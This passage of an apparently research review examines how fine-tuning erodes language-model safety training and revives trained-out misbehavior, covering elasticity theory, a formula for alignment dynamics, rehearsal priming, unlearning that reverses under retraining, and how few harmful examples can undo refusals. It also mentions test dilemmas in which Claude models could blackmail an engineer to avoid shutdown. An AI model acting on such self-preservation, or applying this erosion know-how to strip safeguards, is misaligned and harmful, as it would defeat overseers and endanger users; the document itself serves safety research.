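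The theorem does not rule out tests that use the weights. A developer could measure how strongly the model responds to small updates, or apply a trial update to a copy and test how the copy behaves. An ordinary harm probe would probably not help. In the proof, only the representation between the two altered matrices changes, so a probe anywhere else would give the same scores for the robust model and the fragile one.

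The theorem shows that a test run before an update cannot establish that the model will be safe afterward. It does not count against testing behavior after the update. The fragile model answered more than 90% of the AdvBench requests unsafely after the harmful step, so even a short refusal test at that point would have detected the problem.

### Rerunning a refusal test

A simple alternative to internal monitoring is to send the model a fixed set of harmful requests after every change. The tester already knows the requests are harmful, so the test needs no probe to recognize them. It also works through a provider's service and on models whose safety is entirely gone.

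A short test is enough to find severe erosion. If compliance rises from 2% to 75%, a test with 100 requests should produce about 75 unsafe replies instead of 2. If a model complies with a share p of the relevant requests, the chance that n independent requests produce no unsafe replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 330, that chance is about 4%. If the developer runs the test before release and holds back any model that fails, users are not exposed to the erosion it finds.

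A refusal test can only find the kinds of failure it covers. A fine-tuned model can pass a plain test and still fail under adversarial attacks or misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Adding both kinds of prompt to the test, along with harmful requests from the model's specialty, would catch many of these failures. In the OpenAI experiments, for example, a test for insecure code began to show damage at a lower share of bad data than the general misalignment test did.

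Internal monitoring is most useful for problems that no one has thought to test for. A change in an unexpected feature could show a developer where to look, and a behavioral test could then check whether the model misbehaves. But this helps only developers who already check their models carefully. A company that fine-tunes a model on its product catalog and never runs a refusal test is unlikely to install a probe and reset its cutoff after each update. The provider would have to run the checks automatically for such companies, and a refusal test is easier to automate than a probe.

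## Why repair and relapse have the same cause

A repair is a form of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without removing what it learned earlier, then training a model to stop misbehaving may not remove the misbehavior it learned. That misbehavior would then take little training to bring back, for the same reason that safety does.

### The symmetry argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

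1. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without erasing what earlier training taught it, which is why eroded safety is often recoverable.
2. The training that removes misbehavior is training of the same kind.
3. So misbehavior that developers have trained out may be recoverable too.

Relapse is the return of such misbehavior after a little further training.

The first premise has support outside safety. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that were trained on repeated mathematics solutions and then did worse than the original model after a later training stage. Their mathematical ability returned after training on answer format alone. Similarly, in experiments by Glass and colleagues, refusals partly returned even though the edit that had removed them stayed in place.

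The second premise holds because the same training procedure can make a model better or worse, depending on the examples. For instance, training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but training on the same code does not if the user's request explains that it is for teaching or research (discussed in Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*).

The conclusion is only that relapse may be easy, because the amount and variety of training can differ greatly between training that instills safety and training that erodes it. Tice and colleagues used about 150,000 safety examples in the supervised stage of safety training alone, whereas 100 examples can be enough to erode refusals. One kind of training might therefore erase more than the other. The argument also does not explain why earlier behavior survives. Two theories offer explanations, and they differ on which behavior comes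 back.

### Elasticity

According to the first theory, fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) called this tendency elasticity and derived it from data compression.

A language model can compress text by storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training makes the example text more probable, which shortens its code. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it gets the shortest total code by fitting the largest dataset best.

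Ji and colleagues applied this idea to three datasets: a very large one for pretraining, a smaller one for safety training and a much smaller one for later fine-tuning. They proved that, as the third dataset grows,

change in fit to the safety data ≈ C × k × change in fit to the pretraining data,

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data, and C is a constant. Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety training used 10 million, so that k is 100,000. Leaving the constant aside, a little later training would disturb the model's fit to the safety data 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

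They compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the soft one stretches much further. The stiff spring corresponds to pretraining and the soft one to safety training.

The theorem supports elasticity less strongly than the picture suggests. It treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets at once, but developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. The direction of the change is uncertain too. The paper's measure of fit subtracts the compressed length from a constant, so a rise should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret the rise they prove as worse compression. This does not affect the ratio between the two changes, but the ratio alone does not establish that the model moves back toward its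 pretrained behavior. The evidence for elasticity therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly toward that behavior when later training no longer supports the change made by fine-tuning.

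To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama models and saved three versions along the way. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and the reverse. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were large, such as 0.167 against 0.235 for one pair of versions of Llama-2 7B, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions use different texts, so the lower error could also mean that the earlier version's answers were more predictable for any model.

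The rebound experiments are more direct. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the unsafe or negative training began and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The fall later slowed, which they attribute to the models approaching their pretrained behavior.

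Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data. It still appeared when the researchers reversed the order of training on film reviews, using negative text first and positive text second, so rebound is not specifically a tendency toward bad behavior.

A pull toward pretraining can explain why the scores fell, but not why the models with more positive training ended lower than the others. If every model were returning to the same starting point, extra training should at most have delayed the fall.

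### What pretraining favors

If models return to their pretrained behavior, the effect on safety depends on what that behavior was. Tice and colleagues showed how much this behavior can vary. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text about AI, then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action in thousands of scenarios.

A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose to misbehave 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving systems raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved systems also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios that none of them covered.

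Much of the difference survived safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misbehaving action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved systems. But the model pretrained on text about misbehaving systems ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which we would not expect if models were simply pulled toward their pretraining. The models also did not drift back toward their pretrained tendencies when Tice and colleagues trained them further on neutral material.

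The pull toward pretrained behavior would usually be harmful for refusals, since pretrained models tend to refuse less than safety-trained ones. Whether it would reduce or worsen emergent misalignment is disputed. Giordani argues that emergent misalignment is itself a return to pretrained behavior. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: pretrained, safety-trained, and misaligned by training on insecure code. In one test, he measured the probability each version assigned to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The pretrained and misaligned versions assigned similar probabilities, both much higher than the safety-trained version's.

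This resemblance is limited evidence of a return. Giordani also found that the pretrained and misaligned versions spread their predictions over many possible next words, which would make an unusual reply more probable even in a model that rarely gave one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training became misaligned, which is evidence that losing safety training is not the whole cause.

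In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety-trained models are pulled back toward their pretrained versions. From 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they chose the 3,000 with the largest gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients and 3,000 at random. They fine-tuned a model on each set and measured how far its predictions were from those of the pretrained and safety-trained versions.

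| Model | Training examples | ASR | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

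Before fine-tuning, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. The examples that did the most damage to safety also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But many of these examples called for very short answers, unlike chat models' usual long ones, so part of the models' shift toward their pretrained versions may have been a change of style. The researchers also checked whether the large gradients pointed from the safety-trained weights toward the pretrained ones. They found a modest effect in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers, and describe this evidence as preliminary.

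### A theory of behavior during fine-tuning

The second theory comes from *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), which derives a formula for how one step of fine-tuning changes a chosen behavior. Pretraining has no special role in this theory.

Huang and colleagues begin with an alignment score S, the probability that the model's reply belongs to a chosen set of "aligned" replies, averaged over a set of prompts. If the prompts are harmful requests and the aligned set contains the safe replies, S is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR). The "aligned" replies need not be safe. To study emergent misalignment, they put the harmful answers in the aligned set, and the same mathematics applied.

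The derivation has four steps:

1. A change in one token's probability affects S according to how likely the model is to reach that point in a reply, and how much the token changes the chance of an aligned ending. Early tokens tend to matter most because the model is more likely to reach them than any particular point later on. This fits the evidence for shallow alignment.
2. The model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The effect of a change in the logits is proportional to p₊p₋, where p₊ is the probability that the reply will be aligned and p₋ is 1 − p₊. This factor acts as a gate. It is largest, at 0.25, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and falls to 0.09 when p₊ is 0.9 and to about 0.01 when p₊ is 0.99.
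3. Supervised fine-tuning raises the logits of tokens that are more common in the training data than in the model's predictions, and lowers those of tokens that are less common.
4. The resulting change in S therefore has two parts. The driving force depends on the training data, and the rebound force depends on the model's own predictions.

A matrix called the kernel describes how much training on one token in one context changes the logits of other tokens in other contexts. The kernel is far too large to measure fully in a real language model, but the formula becomes simple in the identity-kernel case, where training on a token changes only that token's logit.

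### A worked example

Suppose every answer is a single token. Let a be the probabilities of the different refusals, given that the model refuses, and b the probabilities of the different bad answers, given that it doesn't. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Let d be the probabilities of the same tokens in the training data. Then, for a small learning rate η,

ΔS ≈ η p₊p₋ × (driving force + rebound force),

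driving force = Σ(a − b)d,

rebound force = −p₊Σa² + p₋Σb².

The sum Σa² measures how narrow the refusals are. It is 1 if the model always uses the same refusal and 0.2 if it uses five equally often. No token is both a refusal and a bad answer, so the formula needs no further terms.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same sentence, and otherwise gives ten different bad answers equally often. The rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, which pushes toward bad answers. If the model instead used five refusals equally often, the force would be −0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.17, so varied refusals would reduce the rebound by about four-fifths.

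Now suppose a model refuses only 10% of the time, using the five refusals, and otherwise gives one stock bad answer. The rebound force is −0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = +0.88, which pushes toward safety. Swapping the labels "refusal" and "bad answer" reverses the sign of the formula and changes nothing else, which is the symmetry argument in mathematical form.

The rebound force acts only during training, and training data can cancel it. In the earlier example of a model with one refusal sentence, the rebound force is −0.89. If the new data consist only of that sentence, the driving force is +1, and S rises slightly. If they consist of tokens that the model almost never produces in this context, the driving force is close to 0, and the rebound lowers S. If they consist of the ten bad answers in equal proportions, the driving force is −0.1, so the total force is −0.99, most of it from the rebound.

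Because of the gate, the most strongly aligned models may not always lose their alignment fastest. The table shows the rebound for a model with one refusal sentence and ten equally likely bad answers.

| Probability of refusing | Rebound force | Gate | Rebound × gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.989 | 0.0099 | −0.010 |
| 0.90 | −0.890 | 0.0900 | −0.080 |
| 0.50 | −0.450 | 0.2500 | −0.113 |
| 0.10 | −0.010 | 0.0900 | −0.001 |

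The force is strongest when the model almost always refuses, but it then has little effect on S. With the same training, this model would lose refusals about eight times as fast when it refuses 90% of the time as when it refuses 99% of the time. Seeing almost no change in the first few steps of fine-tuning therefore doesn't mean that the next steps will be equally harmless.

### Narrow and varied safety training

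Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrow training on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the pretrained versions, with a little general instruction training, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. They then trained each model to respond safely to the same harmful requests with one of four sets of replies:

- a single refusal sentence
- ten refusal sentences
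- full safe replies written by another model
- those full replies rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or technical

The models were then trained on either unsafe answers or ordinary harmless instructions. Among equally safe models, those that had learned from narrower replies lost their safety faster. This happened even with harmless instructions, which should do little to push the models away from safety. This suggests that the narrowness of some safety training may be one reason harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals.

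The four sets of replies also differed in length and content, so narrowness may not explain the whole difference. But work outside safety also links narrow training to fragility. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* found that training on repeated solutions made reasoning ability more fragile under later training, and it cites earlier evidence that models forget facts faster after seeing them repeated in the same words than after seeing them paraphrased.

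### Rehearsal priming

The theory also predicts that two models with the same refusal rate can relearn at different speeds. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of the time and otherwise give one of ten bad answers, each equally often. The first once had safety training, so it always refuses with the sentence from that training. The second uses ten different refusals equally often, including that sentence. Both models would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%.

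When both models are trained on the sentence again, the driving force is 1.0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Adding the rebound forces of −0.01 and +0.08 gives totals of 0.99 and 0.18, so the first model initially relearns about 5.5 times as fast. Its earlier training still affects which refusal it gives, although it refuses no more often. Huang and colleagues call this faster relearning "rehearsal priming".

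The same calculation describes relapse if we consider bad answers instead of refusals. A repaired model might misbehave as rarely as one that never had bad training, but if its few bad answers still resemble the old training data, training on that data again will make it misbehave sooner than the other model.

To test this, the researchers trained models in three stages, with 8,192 examples available for each:

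1. They trained the model toward a behavior for between 128 and 1,024 steps.
2. They trained it in the opposite direction until its score was back at the starting level.
3. They trained it again on the data from the first stage and measured how fast the behavior returned.

For safety, the first and third stages used safe replies to harmful requests, and the second used unsafe ones. For emergent misalignment, the first and third stages used harmful advice, and the second used good advice. The researchers also ran the experiment with positive and negative film reviews, in both orders.

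Matching the scores after the second stage is the most important part of the design, because a model that was still a little safer would reach high safety sooner. The researchers checked the models after every step near the target and chose the point where the score was within 0.5 percentage points of the original for safety and film reviews, and within 3 points for misalignment. The limit for misalignment is looser because that test had only 44 prompts.

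In every setting, the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behavior returned in the third. A few training steps on harmful advice brought back broad misalignment in models that training on good advice had repaired. In the second stage, models also returned quickly to their original level of safety or misalignment, however long the first stage had been.

Differences in answer length may partly explain the speed of that return. They did in Rao and colleagues' work, where the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair once the answer lengths were matched. Length is less likely to explain rehearsal priming, because Huang and colleagues compared models that relearned from the same data.

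### A measurable imprint

Huang and colleagues also looked for the imprint directly. After the second stage, when behavior was back at its starting level, they measured the probability Gemma 2 2B still assigned to the replies from the first stage. The table converts their measurements into a typical probability per token, averaged over three runs.

| Steps in the first stage | Safe replies | Harmful advice |
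|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 25% | 9.8% |
| 128 | 32% | 11.5% |
| 256 | 33% | 11.2% |
| 512 | 34% | 12.2% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 11.7% |

The models' behavior scores matched the original model's, but they still gave the old replies higher probabilities than it did. Most of this difference was already present after the shortest first stage. Part of it may come from the second stage, which trained the models on related questions and could have made all text on those topics more probable. The original model went through neither stage, so the fairest comparison is between the models with longer and shorter first stages. With a longer first stage, the probabilities of the old replies rose steadily for safety but only unevenly for misalignment.

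The measurement also does not show what the imprint consists of. Another model wrote all the safe replies, so a model trained on them for longer might have retained more of their wording and style. That would make the same replies easier to relearn, but it might help less with safety examples written differently.

### How the two theories fit together

Elasticity alone does not explain the imprint. If the second stage had simply returned each model to its pretrained state, the length of the first stage should no longer have mattered. Huang and colleagues see their theory as adding to elasticity, and one model could show both effects.

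The two effects would matter under different conditions. A safety-trained model that complied with harmful requests after pretraining might drift back toward compliance when trained on unrelated data. Its safety training would still leave an imprint, but this would speed up recovery mainly when someone supplies safety examples. If a model's pretrained behavior was mostly harmless and it was repaired after becoming emergently misaligned, unrelated training would tend to keep it well behaved, but a few bad examples could quickly bring the misbehavior back.

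Repair and relapse could have the same cause without being equally likely. Which is more likely would depend on what the model learned in pretraining, how varied its later training was, and what data it receives next.

### Limits of the theory

Huang and colleagues' formula covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data and assumes that the kernel stays relatively stable during training. They have not yet extended the full theory to preference training or reinforcement learning, which make up much of the safety training in current models. The speed of change may also differ between training methods. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that supervised fine-tuning produced misalignment in substantially fewer steps than reinforcement learning did.

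The models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and most had no safety training before the experiments. A model with extensive and varied safety training might respond differently. The researchers also could not measure the two forces in models of this size, so the results agree with the theory's predictions but do not show that the forces caused the results. Other theories of forgetting also predict faster relearning.

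Despite these limits, the matched experiments support one of Huang and colleagues' main warnings, which is not to judge a model's alignment by its behavior alone. Bakman and colleagues had to build their fragile models deliberately, but here ordinary fine-tuning produced models that behaved alike but relapsed at different speeds. So a developer who plans to fine-tune a model has reason to find out how others have already trained it.

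Neither latent safety nor latent misbehavior affects anyone until it shows in the model's behavior. Latent misbehavior becomes a danger when someone trains the model further, and the people most likely to choose data that revives it are those who want it back.

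## How evenly repair and relapse compare in experiments

The symmetry argument implies that relapse can be easy, but not that it takes as little training as repair. To compare the two, researchers have to train the same models in both directions, which few have done. Work on making models forget dangerous knowledge provides further evidence, because researchers have tested more thoroughly whether that knowledge comes back.

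### Eroding and repairing the same models

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* used six training methods, first to make models comply with harmful requests and then to repair them. For the first step, the researchers trained four models on 390 harmful questions, 30 from each of 13 categories. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,900 other harmful requests, with three judge models voting on each reply.

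| Model | ASR before training | ASR after the least effective method | ASR after the most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 41% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 56% | 78% |
| GLM-4 9B | 25% | 34% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 2% | 80% |

Five of the six methods left Gemma 2's attack success rate at 23% or less. With one method, a single harmful example from each of 13 categories sharply raised the other models' rates, and five examples per category had about as much effect as 30.

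The researchers then tried to repair versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with two public sets of safety examples, one of 500 and one of 950. The larger set worked better, but repair was often partial. In one run with the smaller set, Llama's ASR fell only from 74% to 63%. Since the original model's ASR was 35%, the repair reversed 11 of the 39 points of damage, or 28%. Some repair methods also raised Gemma 2's ASR when the first step had failed to misalign it.

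Repair used dozens of times as much data as erosion here, but the researchers varied the number of examples only when eroding safety. A much smaller repair set might have worked as well, given that Zhang and colleagues repaired safety with one example.

The kind of data probably mattered more than the amount. Each harmful example paired a direct answer with a standard refusal, so the contrast was the same every time. The public safety sets pair two replies and mark one as better, but the better reply may only be the less harmful of the two. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in their own 390 examples and used them for repair, repair worked better than with either public set. Much of the apparent difference between repair and relapse may therefore come from the examples.

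### Five rounds of erosion and repair

The same team eroded and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row, using one training method throughout. With the 500-example repair set, the model soon stopped responding to repair, and its ASR settled at about 77%. With the other two sets, repair and erosion both gradually became less effective, so the ASR measured after each repair rose slowly from round to round and the ASR measured after each erosion slowly fell. General ability declined modestly.

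This happened even when the repair used the same examples with the replies swapped, so training in one direction did not simply reverse training in the other. One possible reason is that each round added new changes to the weights without removing the earlier ones. The researchers did not test this explanation.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with rehearsal priming, which should make a familiar behavior return faster each time, because the two experiments measured different things. Huang and colleagues brought their models back to the same score and then measured how fast the models relearned. In this experiment, each round began wherever the last one had ended, and the researchers recorded the score after a fixed amount of training. A model could relearn faster at first and still end up at a less extreme score.

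### Suppressed or overwritten refusals

The researchers also examined whether Gemma 2's refusals survived inside the network. They gave the model one violent request and decoded each layer's activations into the most likely words for the start of the reply. In the original model, these words were apologies in layers 27 to 42. One training method left this pattern almost unchanged, and another replaced the apologies with hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After the most effective method, words for harming someone appeared from layer 30 onward. The researchers conclude that this method overwrote the refusals instead of just suppressing them.

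This is weak evidence of removal. The first two methods left Gemma 2's ASR at 9% and 23%. Those models still refused most requests, so it is unsurprising that their layers still favored words of refusal or hesitation. In the third model, a strong tendency to comply could have hidden a weaker tendency to refuse, as seems to have happened in the eroded models Guo and colleagues studied. To test this, someone would have to retrain the third model on safety examples and compare it with a model that never had safety training.

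### A repair that seemed permanent

Emergent misalignment at first looked much easier to repair than to bring back. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the phases with sound advice first. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model rated it harmful but coherent.

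The model's recovery after about 40 examples of sound advice also seemed to last, because a second full phase of risky advice did not misalign it again. This result would have been strong evidence against the symmetry argument if it had held up.

The cause was the same difference in answer length that had made the repair look so fast. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second phase of risky advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

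Claims of rapid repair are more convincing when the good and bad answers have similar lengths and styles. Otherwise, the model may have learned only a new format that scores well on the test. This is less of a problem for refusals, because a refusal is normally shorter than a harmful answer. For any behavior, the speed of a repair doesn't show whether it will last, which has to be tested by trying to reverse it.

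### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping the rest. It is the best-studied case of developers trying to remove something from a model permanently through training.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, nobody should be able to tell from its weights whether its training data gave the year as 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

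I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer in the training data, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, so the retraining could not teach the model the tested ones. If it answered those correctly more often than guessing would allow, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. They then calculated

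recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. This rate is the accuracy after recovery divided by the original accuracy, so it is higher than the share of lost accuracy that came back. If a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 30% and then climbs to 53%, its recovery rate is 53 ÷ 60, or 88%, but it has regained 23 of the 30 lost points, or 77%. On questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which in this example is a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% is still far too high for the knowledge to have been removed.

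Facts the model had learned in fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays, made it unlearn them and ran the same test. The recovery rate stayed high with one unlearning method but was below 35% with the other two. Since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, those two methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning had taught. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, though they tried only one such dataset.

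Misbehavior learned in a short fine-tuning run may or may not be similarly easy to remove. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of the network and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. Fine-tuned knowledge can survive if the training meant to remove it changes a different part of the model.

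Forgotten content can return without anyone training on similar content. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget some of their training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Training on only the remaining examples brought that accuracy back to nearly 100%. In a model that had never seen the forgotten examples, accuracy on them stayed at 50%.

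### Making removal last

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearning reverses so easily. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most. A few dominant directions, shared by many texts, account for most of the variation. Standard unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model, they found that

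share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is the variation along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose cT is 3. Along a direction with σ² = 1, retraining reverses 95% of the change, but along one with σ² = 0.01 it reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), that pushes the change into the minor directions. They tested it with questions about cyberattacks, retraining each model on some of the unlearned facts and then asking about others.

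| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU, a standard method | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Most of the improvement in the table comes from CIR, an earlier technique that removes the dominant directions from each training update. When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to MLP Breaking without CIR, accuracy after retraining was still 52.0%, so MCU is not enough by itself. Their explanation still looks sound, since both techniques avoid the dominant directions.

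If the same explanation holds for behavior, the quickest repairs may be the easiest to reverse. The one-example repair works through a few strong directions that many refusals share. A brief repair may also be easy to reverse because it moves the model's weights very little. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning helps predict how well the unlearning resists reversal.

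A more drastic approach is to discard the old weights. Lee and colleagues, whose bilingual model retained hidden knowledge of Korean, also trained randomly initialized networks to copy the outputs of unlearned models. A new network can learn only what is present in those outputs, so most of the hidden knowledge did not carry over. The copies relearned the forgotten material far more slowly than the unlearned models did, and some were almost as slow as models that had never seen it. The approach works less well if the unlearned model's outputs still contain traces of what it was supposed to forget.

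Copying a model into a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise.

The number α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. Lee and colleagues then trained the damaged model to copy the unlearned one until its general ability returned. Higher values of α made the removal more durable but required more training. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. On a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B, the method lowered general knowledge scores by about 5% and did no better overall than some rival methods. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little training after the damage.

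Newer methods have not closed the gap. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than several rivals but less well than retraining without the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports that both its own method and a strong competitor become less effective after a single training pass over the forgotten material. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites evidence that unlearning and safety fine-tuning are about equally fragile because both mostly hide knowledge. Developers can make removal last only partly or at great expense.

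Lasting removal could harm safety as well as help it. Copying a repaired model into a new network might not carry over its latent misbehavior, but copying an eroded model might not carry over its latent safety either. Both outcomes are conjectures, because Lee and colleagues tested only knowledge and abilities. Xiao and colleagues warn that people could use more durable unlearning to remove safe behavior.

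### Asymmetries between repair and relapse

Even if the same mechanism makes both repair and relapse possible, several differences affect which is more likely or does more harm.

**Ordinary data.** Most people who fine-tune a model are trying neither to repair it nor to misalign it, so it matters whether ordinary data make it safer or less safe. Ordinary data usually weaken refusals, since even training on harmless instructions can make a model comply with harmful requests. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that training on unrelated tasks can also reverse unlearning. But ordinary data more often reduce emergent misalignment than worsen it. Training on ordinary conversations removed nearly all the misbehavior that Dubiński and colleagues could detect with standard tests.

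Someone who repairs a model has to preserve its usefulness, keep it from refusing harmless requests and check many kinds of behavior, while someone who wants harmful answers can ignore most of this. They still need a capable model, but eroding its safety need not make it much less capable. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, the most effective method lowered the models' average score on four tests of general ability only from 74.7 to 73.6. The developer who pays for a repair also gets only part of the benefit, because much of it goes to people the model might have harmed.

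A repair has to work for nearly every harmful request, but a person planning one kind of crime only needs the model to relapse on that topic. Suppose a safety test covers ten topics equally and a repaired model has an ASR of 0%. If the model then relapses completely on the topic that person needs, its ASR rises only to 10%, even though it now answers all of their harmful requests.

**Depth of learning.** Thirteen examples are too few to teach a model how to answer 1,900 different harmful requests, so the knowledge and the habit of answering questions must come from earlier training. The examples only remove an obstacle. Compliance with harmful requests is therefore deeply learned, even if the training that brought it out was brief. Emergent misalignment may be learned less deeply if the model's earlier training contained little that resembles it and the training on bad advice was short. In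 the experiments by Huang and colleagues, misbehavior returned more slowly when the original bad training had been shorter.

Relapse is the greater worry for refusals, because ordinary data, cost and depth of learning all tend to favor compliance. For emergent misalignment, ordinary data favor repair, and depth of learning may too, so an accidental relapse seems less likely, although a determined person could still cause one.

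### Deeper alignment training

Developers might make relapse harder and repair easier by teaching models good values through long and varied training. A few bad examples might then change a model less, and a repair would have more good behavior to build on.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well different kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training directly on similar cases improved the models' scores on this test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about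 Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

The researchers also checked whether the improvement survived later training. According to a summary on the personal blog ice-ice-bear (2026), they gave versions of a small Claude model different alignment training and then trained them all with reinforcement learning. The better-aligned versions kept their lead on all three alignment measures. But the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. The result does not show how the models would respond to training on harmful examples or to a customer's fine-tuning.

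Other work at Anthropic also suggests that teaching broader principles helps. The *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teaching models the content of the document that sets out their intended behavior improved how they generalized from later alignment training.

Deeper training would probably not remove the symmetry. Elasticity and the theory of Huang and colleagues apply equally to good and bad behavior, so someone with enough data and computing power could train misbehavior just as deeply. But few people have those resources. If a handful of bad examples were no longer enough, accidental relapse would become rarer and deliberate relapse would become more expensive.

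Refusals may benefit less than honesty or good judgment, because refusing conflicts with the model's habit of being helpful, which developers also train deeply and want to keep. The rest of the model's training doesn't support bad financial advice in this way.

A direct test would compare a deeply aligned model with an ordinary one. Researchers could train both on the same bad examples, repair them until their scores matched, and then train them on the bad examples again. If the deeply aligned model took longer to misalign, less time to repair and longer to relapse, the deeper training would have made repair easier than relapse. If it only started with a better score and then changed as quickly as the ordinary model, the deeper training would not have changed the balance between repair and relapse.

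## Open-weight models

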